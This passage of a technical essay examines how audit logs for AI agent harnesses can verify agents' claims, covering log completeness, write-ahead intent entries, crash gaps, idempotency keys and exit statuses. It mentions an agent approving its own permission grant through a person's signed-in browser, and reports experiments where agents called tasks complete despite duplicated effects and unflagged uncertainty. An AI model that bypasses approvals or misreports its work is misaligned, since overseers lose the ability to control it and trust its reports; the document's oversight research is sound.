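Signatures protect the integrity of the entries in a log, but they do not show that the log is complete, meaning that every event of the relevant kind has an entry. If an agent takes an action and never logs it, the signed entries verify just as they would if the action had not happened. Hash chains have the same limit, and so do copies of the log's fingerprint held by another party, if that party receives only the entries that the agent submits. Nian and colleagues grade the protection of logs from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed, but even a log with the highest grade can omit a relevant event.

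Financial auditors test completeness separately from whether recorded events are real. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a US auditing standard, distinguishes "occurrence", meaning that the recorded transactions took place, from completeness, meaning that the financial statements include all the transactions they should. The international standard, as quoted by the accountancy body ACCA, adds to occurrence that the events must pertain to the entity under audit. The fourth email fails this added requirement because it was certainly sent, but nobody can tell whether the agent sent it. Zhao and colleagues recommend matching the agent's log against an independent record in both directions. Unmatched entries in the agent's log raise doubts about occurrence, and unmatched entries in the independent record raise doubts about the log's completeness.

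Brömme turns completeness into a simple ratio:

C = M / N

Here N is the number of events that should have been recorded, and M is the number of those with a validated entry in the log. If the agent sent all four emails in the example, C is 3/4. An auditor who took N from the agent's own log would get 3/3, because the missing email would not be counted in N either. N must therefore come from another source, such as the gateway or a list of required events written beforehand. Even then, a ratio of 1 shows only that the log has validated entries for the events someone expected.

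### If the audited party can invent entries

The assumption that an audited party omits entries but never invents them is often false. Dai and colleagues made a harness insert a sentence that the model had never produced, and nothing in the harness's record exposed it. People invent entries too. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records kept for accountability.

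The negative results still hold without the assumption that nothing is invented. Allowing invention adds possible histories and removes none, so any two histories that left the same records before still do. Support therefore still requires coverage, which signatures do not provide.

The positive results are weaker here because the proof that one exception is enough assumes that the action took place, and an entry written by the audited party no longer guarantees that. For tx-23, the gateway's record proves that an email left the account, but if the account is shared, as it was for the fourth email, only the agent's log shows that the agent sent it. If a person had sent the email and a faulty harness had logged it as the agent's, the records would be the same. The claim about the agent could then be true, so a sound rule would have to return "undecidable". An agent's lack of motive to invent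 evidence against itself is a fair reason to believe the entry when the worry is deliberate deception. It carries less weight when the worry is a software fault, because a fault doesn't depend on a motive.

Dropping the original assumption most weakens claims that something happened. Under that assumption, a harness's entry for a test run was enough to show that the run took place. Without it, the entry needs a matching one from an independent recorder. Inspecting the entry more closely can't replace this second record. Brandes built automatic checks for records of decisions and found that a false record could pass all of them, because they test whether a record is well-formed and consistent. Checking whether it is true requires information from outside the record.

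The model depends on independent writers recording accurately and on approvals under a signed-in account coming from the account's holder. These assumptions can also fail. If an agent can operate the browser in which that person is signed in, it may be able to approve its own grant, and the server's log would look the same as if the person had approved it.

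## Writing a log entry before each action

Suppose a harness sends an email and crashes before recording it. If it logs only finished actions, its log looks the same as if it had crashed just before sending. An entry written beforehand shows which email the harness was about to send. It can't show whether the email went out, but it tells an auditor what to look for in the mail server's records. For decades, databases have logged changes before making them. Only part of their method carries over to agents, because much of it relies on the database controlling its own data.

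### How a database uses its log

*ARIES* (1992), by Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, describes the method in detail as part of a recovery system designed at IBM. ARIES protects transactions, which are groups of changes that must take effect together or not at all. A bank transfer, for example, subtracts an amount from one balance and adds it to another. The database reads and writes the balances in fixed-size blocks called pages. A transfer would go roughly as follows.

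1. The database subtracts 5 from the first balance in memory and appends a record of the change to the log. The record has a log sequence number, higher than that of any earlier record, and enough information to repeat the change or reverse it. The database also copies the number onto the changed page.
2. It adds 5 to the second balance in the same way.
3. It appends a record that the transaction is complete and writes the log, up to and including that record, to stable storage, meaning storage that survives a crash. Mohan and colleagues call this forcing the log. The transaction does not count as complete until the force has finished.
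4. It writes the changed pages over the old ones on disk when convenient. It may do this before the transaction is complete, but never before the information needed to reverse the changes is on stable storage.

After a crash, the pages on disk may lack changes from finished transactions and contain changes from unfinished ones. ARIES repairs both faults in three passes over the log. The analysis pass finds which transactions were unfinished and which pages may be out of date. The redo pass repeats every logged change that is missing from the pages, including changes from unfinished transactions, to restore the database to its state at the crash. The undo pass then reverses the unfinished transactions, starting with the latest change.

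The redo pass in ARIES uses the sequence number on each page to avoid applying a change twice. A log record may describe an operation, such as "add 5", and repeating it would make the balance wrong. ARIES therefore applies a change only if the page's number is lower than the log record's. It also logs each reversal, so if the machine crashes again during recovery, the next attempt does not reverse the same change again.

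### What makes an entry durable

An entry is durable if it survives the failures that the log is meant to cover. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually reports success while the data is still in memory. Data held there survives if the program crashes, but not if the machine loses power. To protect against power loss, the program has to ask the operating system to send the data to the disk and wait for confirmation, which on Unix it does by calling fsync.

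The confirmation that an entry has reached permanent storage can be false, because there are more caches below the operating system. *Reliability*, a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, describes caches in the disk controller and in the drive itself, some of which lose data if the power fails before they write it out. The chapter warns that, by default, many solid-state drives ignore commands to empty their caches. It makes the administrator responsible for checking the hardware, since the operating system can do little to confirm that data has been permanently stored. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Reliable Writes*, a database that receives a false confirmation can end up corrupted after a crash. An effects log kept as a simple file might lose only its last few entries, but those entries describe what the agent was doing when the machine failed.

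Power can also fail partway through a write. Drives write in sectors, commonly of 512 bytes, and PostgreSQL typically writes 16 of them at a time, so a crash can leave some sectors new and others old. PostgreSQL adds a checksum to each log record to detect damage, and an effects log can do the same. If the harness always waits until the whole intent entry is on disk before acting, then when a crash cuts an entry short, the action it describes had not started.

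A database setting can remove the wait. SQLite is a small database engine that runs inside other programs. According to its documentation, when SQLite is in write-ahead mode, the "FULL" setting makes it flush its log to disk at every commit. With "NORMAL" it skips that flush, and recent transactions may be lost after a power failure. A harness that kept its effects log in an SQLite database set to "NORMAL" could send an email while the intent entry was still only in memory.

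The effects log also has to be ordinary rows in the database, because SQLite, like PostgreSQL, recycles its own write-ahead log. By default, SQLite does this once the log reaches about 4 MB. A bug in the database engine can still damage those rows. In March 2026, SQLite's developers fixed a bug in the write-ahead mode that could, in rare cases, corrupt a database. The bug had probably been there since they introduced the mode in 2010.

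### An intent entry and an outcome entry

An agent's harness can follow the same order.

1. The model requests an action, and the harness appends an intent entry describing it.
2. The harness forces the entry to stable storage and waits for confirmation.
3. It carries out the action.
4. It appends an outcome entry that refers to the intent entry, and forces that too.
5. It passes the result to the model.

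If the harness forces the outcome entry to disk before the model sees the result, the model never reports on a result that is missing from the log. The harness has to force the log more often than a database does. A database can make many changes in memory and force the log once at the end, because none of them has reached the data on disk yet. But an email leaves as soon as the harness sends it, so its intent entry must already be on disk.

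For the test run in the date-reading case, the two entries might look like this, with the hashes shortened.

```
{"seq": 41, "time": "2026-10-05T14:03:07.218Z", "type": "intent",
 "tool": "shell", "args": {"command": "pytest tests/", "dir": "/work/dates"},
 "input_hash": "sha256:9f2c..."}

{"seq": 42, "time": "2026-10-05T14:03:19.604Z", "type": "outcome",
 "intent": 41, "pid": 5127, "outcome": "exited", "exit_status": 1}
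```

Each field helps to check a different claim that the agent might make.

| Field | Claim it helps to check |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | "I ran the tests after my last edit" |
| Time | "I sent no email on 6 March", when compared with a mail server's log |
| Tool and exact arguments | "I ran the full test suite" |
| Hash of the input | "The tests ran on the finished code" |
| Reference to the intent entry | "I ran this command once" |
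| Process identifier | "This exit code came from the test run" |
| Outcome | "The command finished", as opposed to timing out |
| Exit status | "All tests passed" |

The log entry has to record the exact arguments because small differences change what a command does. "pytest tests/" runs every test in the directory, while "pytest tests/test_dates.py" runs only those in one file, and an agent could describe either as running the tests. The entry should also include the working directory and any variables the command uses, since these can change the result too. In the pytest case described earlier, an undefined variable stopped the command before it ran any tests.

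The input hash is a fingerprint of the project's files, taken just before the command starts. If the agent edits a file after the tests, a new hash will differ from the one in the entry, showing that the test result no longer applies to the finished code. The hash misses changes to files that the harness doesn't include in it, and changes that another program makes between the hashing and the test run.

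The operating system gives each running program a number called a process identifier. The intent entry can't include this number because the harness writes that entry before the process exists. The harness could write another entry as soon as the process starts, which would show that the command had begun even if the harness crashed before the command ended. Operating systems reuse these numbers, so an identifier is only useful together with a time.

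Log entries for actions that change an outside service need more fields. The blog post *Your Agent Needs a Write-Ahead Log* (2026) recommends saving the conditions the agent observed beforehand and the evidence of success it expects to find afterward. For an email announcing a release, the entry might record that the release exists and that the message should appear in the sent folder. After a crash, someone reading the log could then check the sent folder for the message. The post also recommends an idempotency key, an identifier that the harness sends with the request so that the service can recognize a repeat and avoid acting on it twice.

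### Why an agent cannot simply redo or undo

Database recovery works because every change has a known form. ARIES has the information to repeat or reverse each change, and it can check the page to see whether the change is already there. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe et al., 2026), a Meta paper on building agents around a log, points out that an agent's actions have no such structure. An action may be any code the model has just written, and no general procedure can reverse arbitrary code. Repeating the action may also cause harm, since a second run could send every email again.

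An email also has no equivalent of the sequence number on a page. If a harness finds an intent entry for an email but no outcome, it can't tell from its own files whether the email was sent. An idempotency key can solve this by letting the receiving service recognize a request it has already handled, but only if the service supports such keys and keeps them long enough.

Other established methods have similar problems. One saves a snapshot of the whole system at intervals and restores the latest one after a failure. That works for a folder of files on one machine, but it would be impractical for live services that other people are using. Products such as Temporal and Restate run long business processes reliably by recording the result of each step and reusing it after a crash. They need a developer to lay out the steps in advance and specify how to compensate for each one, but an agent's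 model chooses its next step only after receiving the result of the last.

An agent's log therefore has a more limited role than a database's. ARIES recovers a database by changing the data to match the log. After an agent crashes, the log shows only which files, mailboxes and services to check to find out what happened.

### LogAct

LogAct, by Balakrishnan and colleagues, splits an agent's harness into components that communicate by appending entries to a shared log and reading them. Each entry has a position in the log, a clock time and a type. The Driver calls the model, appends the model's output, and appends the action the model requests as an entry of type "intention". Voters check the request and append their votes. The Decider reads the votes and appends an entry that commits or aborts the action. The Executor waits for a commit entry before it carries out the action, then appends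 an entry of type "result".

The log restricts which types of entry each component can append. The Executor, which runs the code that the model writes, can append results but not intentions or commits. If that code tampered with the Executor, later results could be false, but the intentions and commits would still come from other components. This protection depends on isolating the components from one another. In the experiments, the Driver ran alongside the Executor, so the intentions were not fully protected.

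The log's durability depends on where it is stored. Balakrishnan and colleagues built a version in memory, which is not durable, and one in SQLite, which survives a restart but not the permanent loss of the machine. A third version uses a remote store. They also connected the log to Claude Code, without access to its source, through a hook that runs before each action, writes to the log and waits for a response. A hook like this can add intent entries to an existing harness without a redesign, although Balakrishnan and colleagues describe this connection as the bare minimum.

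When an Executor restarts after a crash, it does not repeat the interrupted action, because LogAct is designed to carry out each action at most once, even if some never happen. The Executor appends an entry recording the restart, and the Driver passes this to the model, which proposes ways to inspect the log and the environment and to finish or reverse the work. These proposals enter the log as new intentions, much as ARIES logs its own reversals, and go through the same checks as other intentions.

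Balakrishnan and colleagues demonstrated recovery on one interrupted run. An agent had to compute a checksum for each of 2,000 folders in a large codebase, which usually took one or two minutes. They repeated the task until a run exceeded a three-minute limit, on the eighth attempt, and stopped the agent partway through. They then started a recovery agent and told it to read the intentions in the stopped agent's log, redo the last one, without repeating work if possible, and fix any obvious cause of slowness.

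The recovery agent counted the lines in the output file and found 1,184 finished folders, leaving 816. The logged code showed that the old agent had been listing and sorting every file under each folder, which was slow on a network drive. The recovery agent spent about 31 seconds on inspection, then used a faster method and finished the remaining folders in 0.36 seconds.

The log supplied the slow code, but the count of finished folders came from the output file. When a program processes thousands of items, a single intent entry cannot show how many were done when the program stopped. This task was easy to resume because computing a checksum twice does no harm and the file listed the finished work. A half-sent batch of emails would be harder to recover. Balakrishnan and colleagues report no comparison with an agent that had the task and the output file but no log, so the experiment does not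 show how much the log contributed. They also accept that recovery by a language model cannot be firmly guaranteed.

### L3M

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon in which only one component, the sequencer, writes to the log. Tools, timers, incoming messages and model replies post signals to a queue. The sequencer takes signals from the queue, appends the corresponding records to the log and works out from the log which actions are now due. It records those actions too, and starts them only after storing the records. Each record has a number and a time in milliseconds.

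L3M has one writer, so the order of records is fixed at a single point, which helps with checking claims such as "I ran the tests after my last edit". But its intent and result records both pass through the sequencer, so a fault there could make them wrong in the same way. LogAct uses different components to record intents and results, and if these are properly isolated, the intent record can be correct even when the result record is false.

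LogAct and L3M also differ in how many actions can be unfinished at once. A correctly working LogAct agent has at most one unfinished intention, so a crash leaves at most one action uncertain. L3M's sequencer can handle other events while an action is running, and it uses an identifier to match each result to its action. This lets the agent respond to a message while a slow tool runs, but a crash may leave several actions uncertain.

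If something kills the L3M process, the next one reads the log, closes whatever was left open and continues. Eisenach and colleagues say that this recovers the conversation but not the state of the outside world. Performing an action and recording its result are still separate operations, so after a crash between them, the outside service may have to reconcile the request or be able to receive it twice. L3M can undo some file edits because it keeps the bytes that each edit replaced, but it can't undo a web request.

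### Entries that nobody waits for

Many programs send their log entries to another component and carry on without waiting for them to be saved. As long as nothing goes wrong, the log looks the same as it would if the program had waited. Stately's *The event log*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents as state machines (programs that move between a fixed set of states), describes both arrangements. With the "store" option, the program doesn't call a model until all earlier entries are safely written, and a failed write stops the run. With "onEvent", the program hands each entry to the developer's own code and never waits, so an entry is lost if there is a crash before that code saves it.

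Whether the harness waits for the intent entry affects what a missing entry means. If it always waits, an action without an entry did not go through that harness, unless someone deleted the entry or the storage lost it. Otherwise, the action may have happened and its entry been lost in a crash. Such a crash would tend to lose entries for the actions just before it, which are often the ones an investigator cares about. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that an attacker who controls what an agent reads could also cause gaps by overflowing a log buffer.

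Waiting for a log write before acting does not help if the harness logs the wrong thing. Stately's log records what the program received, such as a user's message or the result of a finished call. It has no entry for the decision to start a call, because the program can recompute that decision by replaying the earlier entries through the same state machine. This is enough to resume a run. An auditor could read an intent entry by itself, but without one would need the same version of the program to reconstruct what it was about to do.

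### What an intent entry proves

An intent entry shows that the component writing the log received a request for a particular action, with particular arguments, before it wrote the next entry. If another system received a copy of the entry at 14:05, the request came no later than 14:05, whatever the entry's own timestamp. Without such a copy, the recorded order and times are only as reliable as whoever can write to the log.

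An intent entry doesn't show that the action happened. The harness may have crashed before starting it, a check may have blocked it, or the tool may have failed immediately. Suppose the log holds an intent entry for a command that deletes a database but no outcome entry, and the auditor trusts the log's writer. The entry contradicts the claim "I never tried to delete the database", but the log alone can't settle the claim "I did not delete the database". Inspecting the database would probably settle the second claim.

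An outcome entry adds the writer's account of how the action ended, but that account may not match what the action did. A mail program can report success after queuing a message that never arrives. The *Write-Ahead Log* post therefore recommends checking the outside world again after the action and recording the result. For the release email, the harness would check the sent folder or ask the mail server about delivery before recording the outcome.

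One intent entry can also cover many effects. An entry for "run cleanup.sh" names the script, but the script may delete a thousand files and call an outside service. Saving a hash of the script with the entry lets an auditor confirm which version the harness was about to run, but the individual deletions remain unrecorded unless the harness performs each one as a separate action or another recorder observes them.

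Intent entries are most useful for showing that an agent did not act. If every action must pass through a writer that saves an entry before letting the action start, and the log has no gaps, then finding no entries after the tests supports the agent's claim "I changed nothing after the tests". A log of finished actions could not support this claim, because the agent might have started an edit that was never logged. The conclusion again depends on the agent having no other way to change the files.

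### What the entries cost

These log entries are small. Shah and Kathrotia built a Python layer that records actions and other events in an agent harness, and measured 2,500 records of each of eight types. A record of an action averaged 711 bytes and took a median of 22.1 microseconds to produce. The average across all eight types was 524 bytes, so a thousand records would take up about half a megabyte. The median coding session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection had 59 actions. If every action had an intent entry and an outcome entry of 711 bytes each, the log for that session would take up about 84 kilobytes.

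The measured times probably leave out the wait for the entry to reach a disk, since 22 microseconds is very short for a durable write. That wait is still likely to be short compared with the model's response time. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' test, an agent wrote, compiled and ran a small program in about 30 seconds, and calls to the model took most of that time, even when the log was in a store spread across distant locations.

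The log of that test was just under 80 kilobytes, even though it included the model's output as well as the actions. About 70 kilobytes was the harness's initial instructions to the model, which the log needs to hold only once. The other 10 kilobytes accumulated in 30 seconds. At that rate, an eight-hour run would produce roughly 10 megabytes, or more if the commands printed a lot of text.

For large inputs and outputs, Shah and Kathrotia keep the full content in another store and put only its hash and location in the record. This keeps the records small, but the content still takes up space, and the hash is of little use to an auditor if someone has deleted the content. Screenshots take up the most space. For an agent that works through a graphical interface, Shah and Kathrotia estimate that the screenshots from a thousand recorded events take up between hundreds of megabytes and several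 gigabytes. The harness has to save them at the time because it can't capture them later, when the screen will have changed.

Logging exact arguments also creates a privacy risk, since they may contain passwords, customer data or private messages. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, which only someone with the key can match to the original values, and keeping any text that reviewers need in an encrypted or restricted store. An auditor checking which address an email went to will then need the key or access to that store.

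## Log entries with no recorded outcome

A harness may save an intent entry, carry out the action and crash before it saves the outcome. The log then contains an unresolved entry, meaning an intent entry with no matching outcome entry. The same thing can happen without a crash if the service's reply is lost. An auditor has to consult the service's own records to find out whether the action happened.

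### Three crash points

Suppose the harness sends an email through an outside mail service. Its process could die at any of three points.

```
 step   harness                          mail service
  1     saves the intent entry
        ---------- crash A ----------
  2     sends the request       ----->
  3                                      sends the email
        ---------- crash B ----------
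  4     receives the reply      <-----
  5     saves the outcome entry
        ---------- crash C ----------
```

| Crash | Did the email go out? | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | Intent entry only |
| B | Yes | Intent entry only |
| C | Yes | Intent entry and outcome entry |

Crashes A and B leave identical logs, although the email went out in only one of them. Saving the outcome entry earlier would not help, because if the harness wrote "sent" before step 2, crash A would leave a false entry instead of an incomplete one. The service sends the email on one machine and the harness saves its entry on another, so a crash can always happen between the two.

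Databases that share a transaction can also be left without a record of its outcome, but *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that this is temporary, because the databases run a recovery protocol that settles the outcome. An ordinary outside service runs no such protocol with an agent's harness, so the outcome of a call stays unknown unless the service offers a way to resolve it, such as a status query.

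Extra log entries can shorten the interval in which a crash leaves the outcome unknown. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), a design for protecting budgets when agents delegate work, saves one entry to reserve the money and another to approve the request for sending. If a crash occurs between these entries, recovery can safely cancel the reservation, because the request can't have been sent. After the second entry is saved, a crash leaves the outcome unknown even if the request was never sent. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for companies' agents, distinguishes five intervals in which a crash can occur around a single external call. In the last two, the request has reached the service, but no result has been saved to disk.

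A harness without such extra entries has to leave the outcomes of more actions uncertain. After a crash, the harness described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) closes open calls with the label "outcome unknown, check before repeating", including calls that never started.

### An experiment with the crash in the gap

*Nexus* (2026), a paper from Nexilume Research about its platform for running agents, describes an experiment with a deliberate crash in this interval. A scripted task had six stages, and an outside service added a row to its own database for each. The experimenters killed the agent's process after the service had committed the third row but before the result reached the platform's journal, which stores each operation's status and result. The service and the rest of the platform kept running, and a new process took over the task.

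The experiment covered four ways of recovering, with six runs each. Without a journal, the new process repeated the earlier stages. With a guarded journal, the platform reused the saved results of the first two stages and paused at the third until the caller ordered a retry. In the third configuration, a setting let the platform repeat the uncertain stage automatically, although the service treated every request as new. The fourth used the same setting, but the service recognized a repeated operation by its identifier and returned the original receipt.

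| Recovery | Rows needed | Rows in the service's database | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No journal | 36 | 54 | 18 |
| Guarded journal, then a retry by the caller | 36 | 42 | 6 |
| Automatic repeat, service ignores identifiers | 36 | 42 | 6 |
| Journal, service recognizes identifiers | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| All 24 runs | 144 | 174 | 30 |

The journal reduced the duplicates from an average of three per run to one, because it held the results of the first two stages. The remaining duplicate occurred because the journal had no record that the third stage had taken effect, and only the service's own check removed it. During every pause in the guarded runs, the service's database contained exactly three rows, so a caller who looked there before ordering the retry could have seen that stage three was finished.

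All 24 runs ended with the correct output, and the platform charged the test account once for each, so neither the outputs nor the charges would have revealed the 30 extra effects. In a companion experiment, a different process crashed, after the journal had saved the third result. The journal cut the duplicates from six per run to none without any action by the receiving side. These experiments show where duplicates come from, but not how often they occur in practice, because the experimenters chose when each crash happened.

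### Neither "it failed" nor "it succeeded"

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer beneath agents, never treats a missing response, a timeout or a dead process as evidence that an action did not happen. Another experiment in *Nexus* shows the danger of assuming that an action failed. A program pressed an "Apply" button on an emulated Android phone, and the experimenters discarded the phone's report before the platform received it. In all six attempts, a separate log on the phone recorded the press, while the platform still listed the command as running. The experimenters then issued six new commands, which raised the number of presses to twelve and left the six original commands unresolved.

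Assuming success is no safer. *Matoi* (2026), a system for authorizing agents' actions, marks an action's outcome as unknown after a crash, even in a test that stops the request before it leaves the machine. An agent that treated such an entry as a success would skip work it still needed to do.

Trying to undo the action can also cause harm. Refunding a charge that never went through gives money away. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* classifies such a reversal as an error even if the final state happens to be right, because the program acted without evidence that there was anything to reverse.

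A program that enforces a spending limit still has to do something with the unknown action, and the cautious choice is to count its cost as spent. *Matoi* keeps the following sum constant:

available budget + cost of all pending, intended, unknown and confirmed steps = total budget

If an agent with a $100 budget crashes during a $30 purchase, the system deducts the $30 whether or not the purchase went through, leaving $70. An auditor therefore can't treat the deduction as proof of purchase.

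### Resolving an entry

An auditor can work through an unresolved entry as follows.

1. Take the name of the service, the exact arguments, the time and the idempotency key from the intent entry. The key is what lets the service recognize a repeated request.
2. Ask the service for the operation with that key. If its records show a completed operation with the same arguments, the action happened.
3. If the service has no such lookup, search its records for the effect itself. This is called a read-back.
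4. If neither query settles the matter, record "unknown", along with the queries, their times and the record that would be needed.

The finding should go into a new entry that cites the service's record, so that the original log stays as the crash left it.

A read-back has to establish that this particular action produced the effect, because an email with the right text might have come from another run or from a person. *Matoi* therefore accepts matching content only if an identifier ties it to the request. If a single check returns several distinct matches, *Matoi* marks a conflict and keeps the action's outcome as unknown, even if a later search returns only one match.

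Ordinary code should search the service for the missing outcome. *Designing Idempotent Write Operations for Business Agents*, a practitioner's guide, warns that a language model may skip this check, misinterpret its result or invent a record. In the guide's design, a program compares the service's answer with the result declared beforehand.

### How idempotency keys work

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that a harness can safely repeat a request by sending the same key with every copy. The service must carry out the request at most once per key and return the original outcome for repeats. The harness then resends the request until it receives a reply, so the request takes effect exactly once.

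The proof requires the key to stay the same on every attempt, which depends on how the harness generates it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identifier, the type of action, the content and a time window:

key = hash(agent, action type, content, time window)

This works if the retry has identical content and falls within the same window. But a model may reword an email on its next attempt, which would produce a different key and allow a second email. *Designing Idempotent Write Operations* therefore builds the key from the run, the step and the tool, and advises against including anything the model wrote. If the content has changed but the key is the same, the service or the harness can report the mismatch instead of sending again.

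Li tested nine models in a sandbox of six simulated services, which could lose a reply, delay a request or deliver it twice. A program counted the effects in the services' ledger. In tests with delayed requests where every service accepted keys, 432 retries reused the original key and none caused a duplicate. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt without a key, and 68% of them caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1", and both retries caused duplicates.

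Many services don't accept idempotency keys. According to *Designing Idempotent Write Operations*, the payment company Stripe does, but Jira, Gmail and Slack don't. If a service accepts them, the harness has to generate the key before it writes the intent entry and record the key in that entry. Otherwise, an auditor won't know which key to look up.

An auditor should also be careful about resending a request to see the response. If the original never took effect, the resend will carry out the action. That may be the intended result when a harness is finishing a job, but it changes the facts the auditor is trying to establish.

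### When a search finds nothing

A search may find nothing because the auditor looked too early. The request could still be in transit, or the service could have acted but not yet updated its search index. Li proves that checking alone can't guarantee exactly one effect when there is no known limit on how late a request can arrive. The proof uses two possible histories after a request times out at time t₀.

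1. In one history, the service never carries out the request. In the other, it does so at t₀ + δ.
2. The service's search results lag by λ. Until t₀ + δ + λ, every search gives the same result in both histories.
3. An agent that is sure to finish the job in the first history has to resend the request at some point.
4. If δ is long enough, the agent sees the same evidence in the second history and resends there too. The original then arrives as well, and the service acts twice.

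A known maximum delay Δ removes the problem, because a search after t₀ + Δ + λ will find the effect if there is one. Suppose a request times out at 14:00 (t₀), the service guarantees to carry out or drop any request within 90 seconds (Δ), and its search index lags by two minutes (λ). An empty result after 14:03:30 then shows that the action did not happen, provided the search covers every relevant record. Li notes that few services document a maximum delay.

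In tests where only the reply was lost, six leading models almost always checked the service and found that the request had taken effect. They duplicated the effect in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still in transit, the same models caused a duplicate in 56% of episodes. Waiting longer only partly helped when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. A rule that assumed a one-hour limit still allowed duplicates in 16% of episodes.

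Excluding actions that were safe to repeat, the leading models duplicated an effect in about 30% of episodes when they could search for it, but in only 13% when the service offered no search. Without search, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened.

An auditor who searches a week later is much less likely to miss an effect that appeared late than an agent that has to decide within a minute. But by then the service may have deleted the record, or someone may have reversed the effect. An empty search is evidence that the action did not happen only if the service keeps records for at least a week and includes reversed effects in the results.

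### Effects that outlast the run

An outcome entry may also not show whether the action took effect. If an agent starts a background job or queues a message, the service may reply "accepted" long before it does the work. The log then records the outcome of the request but not of the job.

Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, propose an open-effects record for operations and resources that may still matter when a run ends. They designed it for evaluators deciding when to score an agent, but it is equally useful to an auditor. The record has nine fields, illustrated below for an agent that queues a newsletter for 18:00 and finishes its run at 17:40.

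| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run and task | Identifiers of the run, the task and any larger group | Run 12, "announce the release" |
| Initiating event | The action, its time, its arguments and its place in the trace | Entry 57 at 17:38, newsletter to all customers |
| Resource and controller | What remains, and which system controls it | A job in the newsletter service's queue |
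| Observation handle | An identifier for querying that system | Job 8841 |
| Effect status | Pending, succeeded, failed, cancellation requested, cancelled, persistent or unknown | Pending |
| Possible transition | States it can still reach, and for how long they matter | Sent, failed or cancelled, until the job ends |
| Cross-run scope | How another run could encounter it | Through the same newsletter account |
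| Verification | The latest system observation, its time and its source | Queue status read at 17:41 |
| Analysis disposition | How the evaluator treats the effect | Unresolved |

The evaluator creates an entry when an action starts something that may outlast the run, then uses its handle to query the system at the end of the run and afterward. The evaluator records the effect's status in one field and the decision about how to treat it in another, so deciding to score the run does not mark a pending job as finished.

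Casheekar and Tangirala demonstrated the problem by replaying fixed tool calls against a local service that accepted each write but applied it up to a quarter of a second later. Scoring at the end of the run marked all 150 delayed writes as failures, but all 150 were marked as successes when scoring waited for the service to finish. Because they set the delays themselves, the counts don't estimate how often real evaluations go wrong. They also reviewed the public documents of ten agent benchmarks and found that six did not state what happens to unfinished work before scoring, although only one reviewer coded the documents.

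The difference between "cancellation requested" and "cancelled" matters because work can continue after the request. *Nexus* describes a twelve-stage task for which the experimenters requested cancellation after three stages. When the task's code did not check for cancellation, the task completed all twelve stages, including eight or nine after the platform had responded to the request. The platform still listed the task as cancelled.

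Casheekar and Tangirala warn that an empty open-effects record does not prove that nothing remains open. Programs that wrap the agent's tools can add entries, as can the agent, but both may miss something. For example, a shell script might start a background process that the wrapper never sees. They recommend checking the record against observations from the system itself where possible.

### What "exactly once" requires

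The agent's log can't show that an action, such as charging a customer, happened exactly once, even if every intent entry has an outcome, because a network may deliver one request twice. The harness then saves one intent and one successful outcome, while the service makes two charges. Li included this fault in the sandbox, and the six leading models caused duplicates in 74% of the affected episodes. The models received no error that might have prompted them to check, and only a key sent with the original request could have prevented the duplicate.

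Agents' reports rarely revealed the duplicates. In an experiment with eleven of the sandbox's twelve faults, 1,279 episodes produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these episodes, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain.

The count has to come from the receiver's record, which has to include effects that someone later reversed. If a service charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the final balance looks right, but the claim that the customer was charged only once is still false. Li therefore counts every execution separately from the effects that remain at the end. The record also has to cover the whole period in which a copy of the request could have arrived. The receiver's signed receipt can prove that one charge took place, but it does not rule out another.

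An auditor still needs the agent's log to see how many charges the agent intended to make. Two identical charges in the service's records might be one purchase charged twice or two separate purchases. If the harness gives each intended purchase its own key and the service records that key, the auditor can match the charges to the intent entries and tell which of the two happened.

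## Capturing and reading exit status

A command that runs on the agent's own machine, such as a test run, often leaves only its printed output and its exit status. The operating system keeps the status only until the parent process collects it, so an auditor cannot query it a week later, as they might with a payment service's records. Even a logged status may have come from a different program than the one the agent's report is about.

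### How a parent collects a status

On Unix-like systems, a parent process starts a child by calling fork, which creates a near-copy of the parent. The child then switches to the program it will run. To find out how the child ended, the parent calls wait, which pauses it until one of its children ends, or waitpid, which can wait for a particular child.

The `wait` call gives the parent process an integer that shows whether the child exited normally or was killed by a signal. A signal is a numbered message, such as a request to terminate, that the operating system delivers to a process. The Linux man page *wait(2)* lists the standard tests for decoding the integer. These tests let the parent distinguish a program that exited with code 9 from one killed by signal 9.

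After a child process ends, the operating system keeps a small record of it, known as a zombie, until the parent calls wait. The record holds the process identifier, the status and the resources the child used. A normal wait removes the record, but a related call, waitid, has an option that reads the status and leaves the record in place for a later call.

A harness can lose an exit status through ordinary programming mistakes. If two parts of it call plain wait, one may collect a status that the other needs. This is one reason the POSIX Programmer's Manual, in *wait(3p)*, recommends waitpid instead. (POSIX is the common standard for Unix-like systems.) If the harness has told the system to ignore notices that its children have ended, the system keeps no status and the later call fails. If the harness ends before the child does, a system process adopts the child, collects its status and discards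 it.

For agents, the most important limit is that a parent process receives exit statuses only from its direct children. A harness usually starts a shell, which then runs the command. *Non-interactive mode*, OpenAI's guide to running the coding agent Codex from scripts, includes a sample in which a request to list a directory appears as "bash -lc ls". Codex starts the shell Bash, so it collects Bash's status. That status matches the status of ls in this simple case, but the two may differ when the command is longer.

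An example program in the Linux manual page shows how a process's status can be lost between layers. The program starts a child and waits for it. In the sample session, the user kills the child with signal 15. The parent collects the child's status, prints "killed by signal 15" and exits with 0. The shell was waiting only for the parent, so it lists the job as "Done".

### Eight bits and death by signal

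Because only the lowest 8 bits of a program's exit number reach the parent, the reported code is the remainder after division by 256:

reported code = number mod 256

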